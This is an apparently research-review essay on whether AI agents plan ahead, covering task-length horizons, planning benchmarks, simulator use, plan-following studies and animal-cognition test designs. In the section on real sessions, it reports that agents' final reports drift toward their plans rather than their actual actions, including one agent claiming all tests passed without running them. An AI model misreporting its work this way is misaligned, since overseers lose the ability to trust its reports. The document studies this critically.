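Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about even odds of completing a 13-step task. At 99%, it has about even odds of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693.

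Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete. On this model, halving the error rate every 3.6 months would be enough to produce METR's trend, even if agents looked no further ahead than before.

Agents can also correct their mistakes. An agent that gets 95% of steps right, but notices and repairs four out of five errors, has an effective error rate of 1%, so it can complete about 69 steps instead of 13. In programming, an agent can often find errors by running the code.

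Agents may make fewer mistakes because they plan better. An engineer who chooses the wrong date format may cause errors in dozens of later steps. Those errors wouldn't be independent, and better foresight would prevent them all. We can't tell from the trend in task length whether agents improved in this way or just became more careful.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Ord applied a continuous version of this model to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same risk of failure λ in every minute of human task time, it completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt). The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, ln 2 / λ. The 80% horizon is ln 1.25 / λ, so the ratio between them is the same for every agent:

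ln 1.25 / ln 2 ≈ 0.32

METR's results for GPT-5 give a lower ratio, 0.18. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes.

GPT-5 therefore fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than the constant-rate model predicts. For a task of about nine hours, four times GPT-5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 6% chance of success, while a logistic curve through METR's two points gives about 24%.

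In 2026 Ord gave up the constant-rate hypothesis and concluded that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. If he is right, good early decisions might be helping the agent later, which would be some evidence of planning.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing different tasks can't show how risk changes within one. Suppose an agent's risk of failure stays constant during each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon across all tasks would still be about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The short tasks include many of the kind it's bad at, and its successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the kind it's good at.

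GPT-5 always completed some tasks of about two hours and never completed others, which suggests that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. The gap between 0.18 and 0.32 is therefore poor evidence that agents plan. Researchers would learn more by recording where each run goes wrong.

### How reliable the horizons are

METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in November with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

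The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because METR's averages leave out people who found a task too hard to finish.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human completion times are too long. METR paid people by the hour, though with bonuses for speed, and many of them were unfamiliar with the work. On problems from METR's own software, its maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired.

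Witkin adds that expertise might speed up work on long tasks more than on short ones, which would make progress slower than METR's trend implies. ErnestScribbler's check doesn't settle this, because it couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian examined whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same improvement. They replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve, so that difficulty for models could rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

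The time a person needs for a task may be an uneven measure of its difficulty, and it is an even less direct measure of the planning involved, because a long task may need only a short plan.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

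| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents failed at a constant rate over time, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The October figure of 46% would then fall to about 21% in the longer group, but agents achieved 35%. As with GPT-5, differences between tasks could explain the higher rate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

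These results look poor compared with a 27-hour horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence at 80% success. For the same models, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam takes this as evidence that benchmark forecasts are badly misleading about real work. But the benchmark horizons in the comparison are estimates from a general index of model ability, not METR's measurements. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If agents can't do a fifth of the short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing access, their success rate on short tasks can't exceed 80%. Naam's post addresses this objection.

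Several differences between METR's tests and OpenAI's work could produce a large gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the company's code. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically.

OpenAI's measure also excludes every task in which a person intervened, even if the agent might have finished alone. A researcher may step in to correct an error, but also to supply information or change the assignment. Fortune (2026) reported in September that over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

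An hour of human work may also mean different things in the two sets of figures. METR counts the time a capable newcomer needs. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, and newcomers again take 5 to 18 times as long, a two-hour task at OpenAI would take METR's testers 10 to 36 hours, which alone could account for much of the gap.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents. The rise from 23% to 46% therefore doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

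The contrast between types of work is more relevant to planning. An agent that monitors a training run can mostly respond to the latest readings, however long the run lasts. An agent that writes code to serve a model has to prepare for conditions that may not arise while it is writing. Agents succeed more often at monitoring, as we'd expect if they react better than they prepare, although the two jobs also require different skills.

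### Can short reactions finish a long task?

METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent can do this by running the program, fixing the first error and running it again. It needs a record of its earlier attempts, which its context can supply, but it doesn't need to foresee the next error.

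An agent that started badly on the original tasks could also usually go back and choose again. Witkin quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work. Very few penalized a single mistake or limited the agent's resources, and the environment usually didn't change unless the agent changed it.

However, METR's tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split into independent parts, so METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Early choices can therefore affect later ones, and an agent that keeps going back to revise earlier choices may run out of the time or tokens METR allows.

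An agent without foresight would rarely complete some tasks. Suppose a job contains five early choices that can't be reversed. Each has two options that look equally good at the time, but only one works later. An agent that ignored the later steps would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, on average. If an agent succeeded half the time, it must have had some way to tell which options would work.

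Even then, the agent might be following good habits. Programmers routinely make backups before they delete anything, and a model trained on their work may do the same without representing a particular future need. In the certificate example, an agent that copies every file from the old server before shutting it down would save the key for Friday's renewal even if, like Gärdenfors's squirrel, it hadn't thought about the future.

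Comparing two versions of one task could help separate planning from repair and habit. Both would take people the same time and begin with instructions that mention an unusual requirement for the final report. In one version, the agent could change the database format at any time. In the other, the format would become permanent after the first hour, and the usual format would make the report impossible. An agent that did well only in the first version would be relying on repairs, while one that did equally well in both would probably have considered the report before choosing the format.

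Success in the second version would still show detachment only from the present time, because the requirement is in the instructions and the report is part of the assigned job. METR likewise scores only the task it assigns, so an agent that completed a 27-hour database migration but let the website's certificate expire would still get full marks.

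## Whether agents can break a goal into subtasks and keep to the plan

A finished task doesn't show how the agent divided the work. Some researchers therefore test the parts of planning separately, on artificial problems where a program can check every answer. Others compare agents' written plans with what the agents then do.

### A small planning problem

Classical planning describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, the facts it changes. The week of the database migration makes a small example:

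| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move the database | Old server on | Database moved |
| Copy the key | Old server on | Key saved |
| Shut down the old server | Old server on, database moved | Old server off |
| Renew the certificate | Key saved | Certificate renewed |

At the start, the old server is on and the agent has done nothing yet. The goal is to renew the certificate and switch off the old server. Once the server is off, nobody can switch it on again.

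Four facts that can each be true or false give 16 possible states. Only nine are reachable from the start through some sequence of actions. In one of the nine, the database is on the new server, the old server is off, and the key is gone. This state is a dead end because the agent can't reach the goal from it, even though every action leading there was allowed.

A landmark is a fact that must become true in every valid plan. Here, "key saved" and "database moved" are both landmarks. Landmarks make natural subtasks because the agent can't finish without them, but they leave some freedom about the order, since five of the 24 ways to arrange the four actions work.

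An agent only has to check two facts to find out whether it may shut down the old server, but it has to consider what will still be possible after the shutdown to see that it should copy the key first.

### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, investigated whether these are separate abilities. They used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with 1,040 questions about planning problems such as delivering packages by truck and plane. The questions form eight subtasks of 130 each. In five of them, the model must:

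- list every action that is possible now
- work out what an action would change
- find the first step in a plan that can't be carried out
- remove unnecessary steps from a plan
- choose a next action that brings the goal closer

The other three subtasks require the model to consider everything that could happen. It must name a fact that can never become true in one, an action that can never become possible in another, and a landmark in the third.

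The researchers tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, reasoned in writing first, or worked in a harness where they recorded their search in files. The files listed the states still to explore, those already visited, dead ends and candidate answers.

To analyse the results, the researchers borrowed item response theory from the design of exams. It estimates how able each test-taker is, and how difficult each question is, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, the probability of a correct answer is a product:

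p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ converts any number into a probability. If the two probabilities for a question are 0.9 and 0.1, the model answers correctly 9% of the time. Raising the first probability to 1 would increase this only to 10%, while doubling the second would increase it to 18%.

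An alternative version adds the abilities together before the conversion, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. It predicted 84.7% of unseen answers correctly, the same as a version with a single ability, compared with 86.1% for the product. The product's advantage is small and rests on only about 30 combinations of model and method. The product describes these models usefully, but it is modest evidence that planning really consists of two abilities.

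The statistics don't identify the abilities, so Huang and colleagues named each one based on the questions it matters most for. They call the first operational reasoning, for questions about single steps and given plans, and the second structural enumeration, for questions about the whole space of possibilities.

Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. In a regression, the coefficients for model size were 4.34 and 0.07, respectively. Written reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. The harness with files didn't help with structural enumeration either. With it, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 1% of the questions in the quarter that most required this ability.

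In one such question, the model had to name an action that could never become possible. It chose a flight between two airports that the plane could have made immediately. It had inferred which places were airports from the plane's location, although the problem listed the airports. Its notes included a reminder to check whether any other location could be an airport, but it answered without checking.

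### Recognising an answer and finding one

The researchers also showed models possible answers and asked whether each was valid. A linear probe trained on the models' activations classified 66% of the answers correctly, while the models' own judgments were right 50% of the time. The probe was right and the model wrong in 32% of cases, and the reverse was true in about 16%.

As in the study of agents on a grid, the probe had the advantage of training on correct answers. Its accuracy was 88% for the effects of an action but only about 58% for landmarks and impossible actions. For questions about the last two, the activations seem to contain less information that a better prompt could bring out.

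Models were much better at choosing an answer than producing one. After written reasoning, they could name an impossible action about 3% of the time. When given four options, they picked the right one 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A planner usually has no such list, so the agent migrating the database has to think of the key by itself.

In one condition of a further experiment, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to explore the possible states. In another, they used planning software to work out which facts or actions were reachable, and put the complete list in the prompt.

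| Question | Reasoning alone | Model's own program | Complete list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First invalid step in a plan | 93.1% | 55.4% | 94.6% |
| Effects of an action | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% |
| All actions possible now | 39.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% |
| Fact that can never become true | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| Landmark | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% |
| Action that can never become possible | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

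Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can use the results of a complete search but can't carry one out. The results for impossible facts support this. A partial list, covering only what fairly short plans can reach, lowered accuracy on those questions from 55% to 37%, probably because the model took anything missing from the list to be impossible. But the complete list made no real difference for landmarks and very little difference for impossible actions, so the search can't be the only difficulty.

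The model's own programs failed mostly because they described the problem incorrectly. For 325 of the 1,040 questions, the program searched correctly, and the final answer was always right. An agent that writes better code could therefore overcome the weakness without looking ahead itself.

### What stronger models can do

None of these models was close to the strongest available. Frontier models do much better on questions about everything that could happen, at least when they reason for long enough.

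*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens sit in places and each step removes some tokens and adds others. In one task, the model must count the arrangements of tokens reachable within a given number of steps. At the hardest level, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the exact number 12.8% of the time with medium reasoning effort, 57.8% with high effort and 86.2% with the highest. Gemma 4 31B, which is only slightly larger than the biggest models in the ACPBench-Hard study, did so 0.2% of the time.

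The kinds of mistakes also differed from the earlier pattern. With more reasoning, models made fewer errors in searching, drawing conclusions and counting, but about as many in working out the effect of a single step. This comparison is rough because the researchers examined at most three failures for each combination of model, difficulty, task and answer type, and used a language model to classify them.

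Some questions about the whole space remained hard even for the best model. At the hardest level and with the highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 92% of the time about whether a net could get stuck, but only 69% of the time about whether the number of tokens could grow forever. Guessing gives 50% on both.

Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 26% on a sample of the whole benchmark, where guessing gives about 25%. It sometimes still wrote a long derivation, but tended to assert intermediate results without working them out. Any planning in its activations wasn't enough to solve these problems without the reasoning mode.

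Frontier models can also write complete plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated problems and one attempt at each, without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

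The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with random letters, so the model could no longer use words like "drive" and "truck" as clues. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. It recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure, and may have drawn on memories of similar problems for those. On the four types it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

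A long valid plan doesn't always require much foresight. In block-stacking problems, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks. This takes extra steps, but it works without anticipating which blocks will get in the way. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner can never come out, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems, while the best conventional planner solved 22. But Gemini was also behind on elevator problems, where an elevator can always go back, so irreversible moves aren't its only difficulty.

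All these problems come with a complete list of facts and actions. The agent in the certificate example might have no such list. It would have to realise that the key is part of the problem before it could search for a plan, and the Petri net and blocks problems don't test whether it would.

### Looking ahead with a simulator

An agent that can't work out where an action leads could try it in a simulator first. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a simulator. The models played two grid games, Sokoban and one about crossing a frozen lake. They also navigated rooms and controlled a robot arm. At every step, the agent could either act in the real environment or try an action in an exact copy of it. Because the copy was exact, bad predictions from the simulator can't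 explain poor results on these tasks.

GPT-5 used the simulator at least once in 21% of its runs, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in nearly all of its runs. On average, access to the simulator raised success by one or two percentage points for the two GPT-5 models and made no difference for one Qwen model. The other six models did up to eight points worse with it. When agents had to simulate each action before taking it, average success dropped further.

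With access to a simulator, GPT-5 improved most in the two games where a wrong move can be irreversible. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in Frozen Lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, though these figures appear to come from only 64 runs of each game. It consulted the simulator in only 14% of Sokoban runs, even though it had rarely solved the game without it. GPT-5-mini consulted the simulator in 88% of Sokoban runs and solved none of them.

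Agents that made more calls to the simulator tended to fail more often, but difficult situations could have caused both. The analysis of individual cases is more informative. Some agents kept replanning without making progress. Agents also tended to simulate the action they already favoured instead of comparing several.

An agent may ignore a simulator because it can predict the result itself, not because it lacks foresight. This explanation is weak for an agent that nearly always fails. However, the nine models in the study all date from 2025 or earlier and don't include Claude or Gemini.

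For image questions, the simulator was a video generator, which GPT-5 never used. The other models' accuracy barely changed, and unclear requests sometimes produced misleading pictures.

### Following a plan from the instructions

Many coding agents receive a ready-made plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which agents fixed bugs in real software. The agents used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. The standard instructions had four phases: look through the code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. In other runs, the researchers removed, added, reordered or repeated phases.

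They scored how closely each run followed the plan as

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all. Order is the largest share of phases whose first occurrences are in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't include. For example, suppose an agent follows a four-phase plan except that it tries to reproduce the bug before looking through the code. Three of the four phases are in order, so it scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

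All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. The other two models showed no clear relationship between following the plan and success. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

Some departures from the plan improved on the instructions. When the researchers told agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway, as most programmers would. This may have come from reasoning that this order was better, or from a habit learned in training. There is some support for habit, because the model's runs mostly followed the standard plan even when it was given no plan.

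Following the plan sometimes hurt performance. Each model fixed a few bugs only when it had no plan. In the standard runs, it had written a faulty test for the bug, then repeatedly patched the code, trying and failing to pass that test. An incomplete plan could also be worse than none. GPT-5 mini relied heavily on validating its patches, and it fixed far fewer bugs when the plan omitted that phase.

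Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all the models. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely with reminders. The reminders contained no new information that could justify returning to the plan, so at least some of its earlier departures must have been lapses. We would expect this on both the prompt-bound and whole-system views.

### Plans, actions and reports in real sessions

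People still make many of the plans that agents carry out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Developers also leave standing instructions for agents in project files. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found that agents followed these more often than not, but with a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and ones they never followed. If agents were simply forgetting instructions as their contexts grew, we would expect compliance with each instruction to vary more.

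In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents, mostly Claude Code, containing 355,942 actions. For each session, they reduced the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and then compared the three.

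Divergence measures how far the actions departed from the plan:

divergence = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence of plan and log) / (length of plan)

A common subsequence is a series of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the agent's actions, possibly with other steps in between. If an agent plans to read, write and run a test, but reads, runs and then writes, the longest common subsequence has two steps and the divergence is 1/3.

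In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps. Both figures are uncertain. A language model extracted the plans, and in a sample checked by hand, 19% of the steps it listed weren't in the agent's text. These steps can be counted as abandoned, which inflates the figures. Matching steps by the six types lowers them, because an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would count as following its plan.

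Developers were no more likely to later change the code an agent wrote if the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this with Lucy Suchman's argument in the 1980s that people use plans as resources and don't let them control what they do. On that view, departing from a plan is an ordinary part of carrying it out.

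The result could also arise if some departures from the plan are sensible and others are lapses, so that their effects cancel out in the average. Later changes to the code are also an unreliable sign of failure, because developers rewrite good code when their needs change and sometimes leave bad code alone.

Agents' reports are no better a guide to what they did. On average, a report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions. When an agent had followed its plan, its report matched the log at least as well as it matched the plan. The further the agent had strayed, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. In one session, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, but it had searched the test files without running them.

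The researchers also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. In one sample, the model accepted 67% of the claims and a human coder accepted 36%, so the researchers did not draw conclusions from the model's verdicts.

### Lapse or revision

In the small planning problem, a program can distinguish harmless departures from the plan from serious ones by checking after each action whether the goal is still reachable. Suppose the agent planned to move the database and then copy the key. Swapping the two steps is harmless, but shutting down the server before copying the key makes the goal impossible. An agent could get no better a divergence score for the swap than for the shutdown.

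Nobody can list every possible state of a real company's software, so evaluators there have to examine why the agent left its plan. A sensible revision responds to something the agent has learned. GPT-5 mini's habit of skipping a phase on easy problems counts as one, since the bug report often already located the fault. In a lapse, the agent leaves the plan without having learned anything new, and a reminder may be enough to correct it.

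An experimenter could test whether an agent drops a step for a good reason or loses track of it by giving two instances of the agent the same plan, which includes copying a key before the old server shuts down. During the migration, the first instance reads that a colleague has already saved the key. The second reads a message of the same length about a different file. If the agent revises its plan for good reasons, only the first instance should drop the step. If both drop it, the agent has lost part of the plan. If both copy the key, the result would be harder to interpret, because a careful engineer might make a second copy anyway.

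## Whether criteria for detached thought can be used to test agents

Someone testing a mind from outside can credit it with an ability it lacks or miss one it has. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was in fact reading the questioner's face and body. Researchers made the opposite mistake with gibbons, which they thought couldn't use tools because the animals ignored those lying on the ground. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poor at picking things up off a floor. When the tools hung from a branch, the gibbons used them readily.

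Voudouris (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warns that tests made for people can lead researchers to overrate or underrate AI systems. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) notes that extra task demands can hide an ability. For example, an agent that fails to copy a key before a server shuts down may have planned to copy it but typed the wrong command. The criteria for detached thought mostly guard against the Clever Hans mistake of crediting a subject with an ability it lacks, and some apply to agents much better than others.

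### Taking away the cue

Hiding the apparatus from an ape removes the cue but leaves the ape's memory intact. An agent's context provides both what it perceives and much of what it remembers, so removing the cue by deleting every mention of the certificate also removes the agent's intention.

That version tests only whether an agent can come up with the renewal by itself. To test whether the agent keeps an intention, the experimenter should remove only the recent cues and leave Monday's sentence far back in the context. Gärdenfors's definition allows this.

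Hidden cues in a test are easy to miss. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave a model puzzles that required choosing between two routes through a network, to find out whether its activations represented the route it didn't take. Sion originally planned to look for the last stop on that route. Before recording any activations, Sion found that this stop also had the lowest reward in all 300 pilot puzzles. The puzzles listed the rewards, so a program that could only find the smallest number would have passed. Sion switched to a stop in the middle of the route.

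A simple way to check the recent text for cues is to show it to a copy of the agent that never received the instruction. If that copy also mentions certificates, the text contains a cue. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they discarded tasks whose final message revealed the answer.

### What an agent needs now

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is harder to apply to agents because an agent has no bodily needs such as hunger. Its training rewarded certain behaviour, but it receives no reward while it works. The best candidate for a present need is the latest request, which strongly influences what models do. In TriggerBench's tasks about returning to an interrupted activity, adding an unrelated request to the final message cut GPT-4o's rate of correct reminders by up to 73 percentage points.

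An experimenter can use this pull to give an agent conflicting needs. Suppose Thursday's instructions penalise every file the agent carries over from the old server. Saving the key then slightly worsens Thursday's result but makes Friday's renewal possible. A jay that stores a food it is tired of faces a similar conflict.

Success would be weaker evidence of detached thought in the agent than in the jay. The jay has to act against its current appetite, whereas the agent reads about both needs in the same form and needs no more imagination to understand a sentence about Friday than one about Thursday. The test is harder if the instruction mentions only the renewal and the agent has to work out that it will need the key.

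Agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning at least have a reward that could play the part of food. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained such agents, which weren't language models, to forage in a simple video game. The game had two patches, and the reward for the nth step in a patch was

r(n) = 30e^(−0.01n)

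A forager collects less and less the longer it stays in a patch, but leaving too early wastes time on travel. According to the marginal value theorem from ecology, it should leave when the patch's yield drops to the average it can expect overall, including travel time. With these numbers, the best stay is about 24 steps when the patches are three squares apart and about 40 when they are nine apart.

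An agent that learned to predict the results of its actions stayed for roughly the recommended time, while one that learned by trial and error, without a predictive model, was far off. In their discussion, Fonseca and colleagues relate the first agent's behaviour to planning for the future and mention the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

The experiment doesn't test that hypothesis. The reward is worth the same to the agent however much it has already collected, so the agent's future need never conflicts with its present one. The patch also changes colour as it runs out, which gives the agent a cue to leave. A proper test would make the reward worth less to an agent that had just collected a lot, and measure whether it stored some for later.

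### New problems and first attempts

Danón's strictest kind of recombination requires a problem the animal has never met. Researchers can seldom be sure that a problem is new to a bird, and they can almost never be sure that it is new to a language model. The model's training text very probably includes many guides to renewing certificates and retiring servers, so an agent that saves the key may be following a published checklist.

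Experimenters can prevent an agent from relying on a remembered procedure by inventing a domain. For example, on a fictional space station, a "tessal" might lapse on Friday unless someone renews it with a "brint", which is available only from a workshop that closes on Thursday. No published guide covers tessals, but the agent may still recognise the type of problem, since many stories involve fetching something before a shop closes. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised several familiar planning problems even after researchers had replaced all the names with random letters. People also rely on familiar types of problem, so a test that ruled this out would disqualify most human plans.

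The single-trial requirement is much easier to meet. Scarf and colleagues point out that children in spoon tests get one trial each, while apes have had 14 to 17. If the experimenter clears an agent's context and external memory before each run, every run is a first attempt, so the same agent can provide a hundred of them.

An agent may have practised similar tasks during training or read about the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 had with the vending-machine benchmark. Experimenters would therefore need to keep their tasks unpublished and write new ones for each generation of models.

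*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* notes that several attempts have not ended the worry that animals in spoon tests simply value the right tool more. An agent might similarly have a habit of saving anything that looks like a key. To control for this, the experimenter could offer the agent five similar keys, one of which is needed for Friday's renewal, and let it save only one file.

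### Delays and new combinations

A delay tests how long an animal can keep a need or a plan in mind. Scarf and colleagues describe an experiment in which three-year-olds found a locked treasure chest in a sandbox and later chose an object to take back to it. The longer the children waited before choosing, up to half an hour, the less often they took the key. Scarf and colleagues suggest that the children were capable of foresight but forgot the original problem.

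Elapsed time alone has little effect on an agent's plan, because an agent that waits overnight and receives no new text resumes with the same context. Ten minutes of database output could disrupt the plan far more. Experimenters should therefore measure the delay in tokens, compactions or new sessions.

Where the delay falls also matters. In most studies of children it comes between the problem and the choice of object, while in the ape studies it comes between the choice and the use. The time from Monday's instruction to Thursday's shutdown tests whether the agent still takes the renewal into account. The time from Thursday to Friday mostly tests whether a saved file is still on the disk, so only the earlier delay provides much evidence about planning.

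The criterion of flexible recombination requires an agent to combine ideas because its own plan calls for it. Language models readily write about a wolf up a tree when asked, but this does not meet the criterion, because the request is the cue.

*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "Popperian creatures" for animals that can try out actions in their heads. Dennett chose the name because their "hypotheses die in their stead". Many famous cases of animal problem-solving have simpler explanations, including trial and error and chaining, in which an animal joins steps it learned separately.

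An agent that reacts to each tool result could also reach a goal without first thinking through the whole plan. To rule this out, the experimenter could put the key's location, the server's closing time and the renewal requirements in three separate documents. If the agent saves the key before the shutdown, it must have combined the facts or been lucky, because it gets no error message until it is too late.

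### A memory modelled on scrub-jays

Some researchers have borrowed the animals' supposed mechanisms instead of the tests. Scrub-jays that have hidden both worms and peanuts go back for the worms while they are fresh and for the peanuts once the worms have rotted. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) used this behaviour as the model for ScrubJay-MEM, an external memory for agents. It records each memory's content, the situation it came from, when the agent stored it, and how quickly it is likely to go out of date.

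The value of a memory falls with its age:

U = V × e^(−π × age / τ)

V is a memory's starting value, τ is the period over which it should be useful, and π is its perishability. A language model estimates π and τ when the agent stores the memory. Stable facts, such as a user's profession, get a π of around 0.05, while passing details, such as this morning's meeting room, get about 0.9.

With a small language model, the system scored 61.6 on questions about the order of events in long texts, compared with 58.9 for the best alternative. With a larger model, it scored 72.8, compared with 78.7 for an ordinary search system. It also did worse than simpler systems on tasks that required comparing old facts with newer ones, because it had suppressed the old ones.

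The main claim is that ScrubJay-MEM copes with storage times it wasn't calibrated on. Bhandari and colleagues measure this with a "generalization gap", which compares accuracy at an unfamiliar, medium delay with accuracy at familiar delays on either side:

gap = accuracy(short) + accuracy(long) − 2 × accuracy(medium)

The ScrubJay-MEM paper treats a positive gap as a sign of success, and its system scored +0.108. But the formula gives a positive gap when accuracy is lower at the unfamiliar delay than at the familiar ones. If accuracy were 40% at both familiar delays and 30% at the unfamiliar one, the gap would be +0.2. Unless the formula is misprinted, ScrubJay-MEM's accuracy at the unfamiliar delay was about five percentage points below its average at the two familiar delays. Its overall accuracy on this test was 37%, compared with 67% for a language model that received the retrieved memories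 with their ages.

The system also has a buffer, inspired by the jays' storing of food for the future, that loads memories likely to be useful for a task before it begins. The task itself prompts this preparation, whereas the jays in the breakfast experiment stored food for the next morning without any cue that evening.

Decay suits memories of perishable facts, such as a jay's memory of rotting worms, better than memories of errands. With π at 0.9 and τ at four days, Monday's instruction would retain 41% of its starting value on Friday, when the agent needs it most. New information can raise a memory's value again, but the basic formula can't make an errand more important as its date approaches.

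### Crossing reminders with current work

One experiment could combine several of the criteria. On Monday, each agent learns that a website's certificate must be renewed on Friday. It can learn from separate documents that the renewal requires a particular key and that the old server, which holds the key, shuts down permanently on Thursday. Each agent may save only one of five similar keys, and the experimenter records whether it saves the right one before the shutdown.

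The test varies the agent's notes file and the work the agent does before the shutdown. The file contains either the line "Renew the certificate on Friday" or an unrelated line of the same length. The work is either related to certificates, such as updating the website's encryption settings, or unrelated, such as converting customer tables. Monday's instruction stays in the context throughout, several hundred thousand tokens back. If compaction removed it, an agent without the note would have no record of the errand, and all three views would predict failure.

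A control group of agents is not told about the renewal. Without this group, nobody could tell how often agents save the right key by luck or habit. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a similar problem in the ape sign-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, which relied heavily on anecdotes and often lacked control conditions.

The percentages below are invented, to show how the calculation works. They assume 100 runs in each cell.

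| Condition | Right key saved, related work | Right key saved, unrelated work |
|---|---|---|
| Told on Monday, note kept | 92% | 88% |
| Told on Monday, note deleted | 74% | 36% |
| Never told | 40% | 20% |

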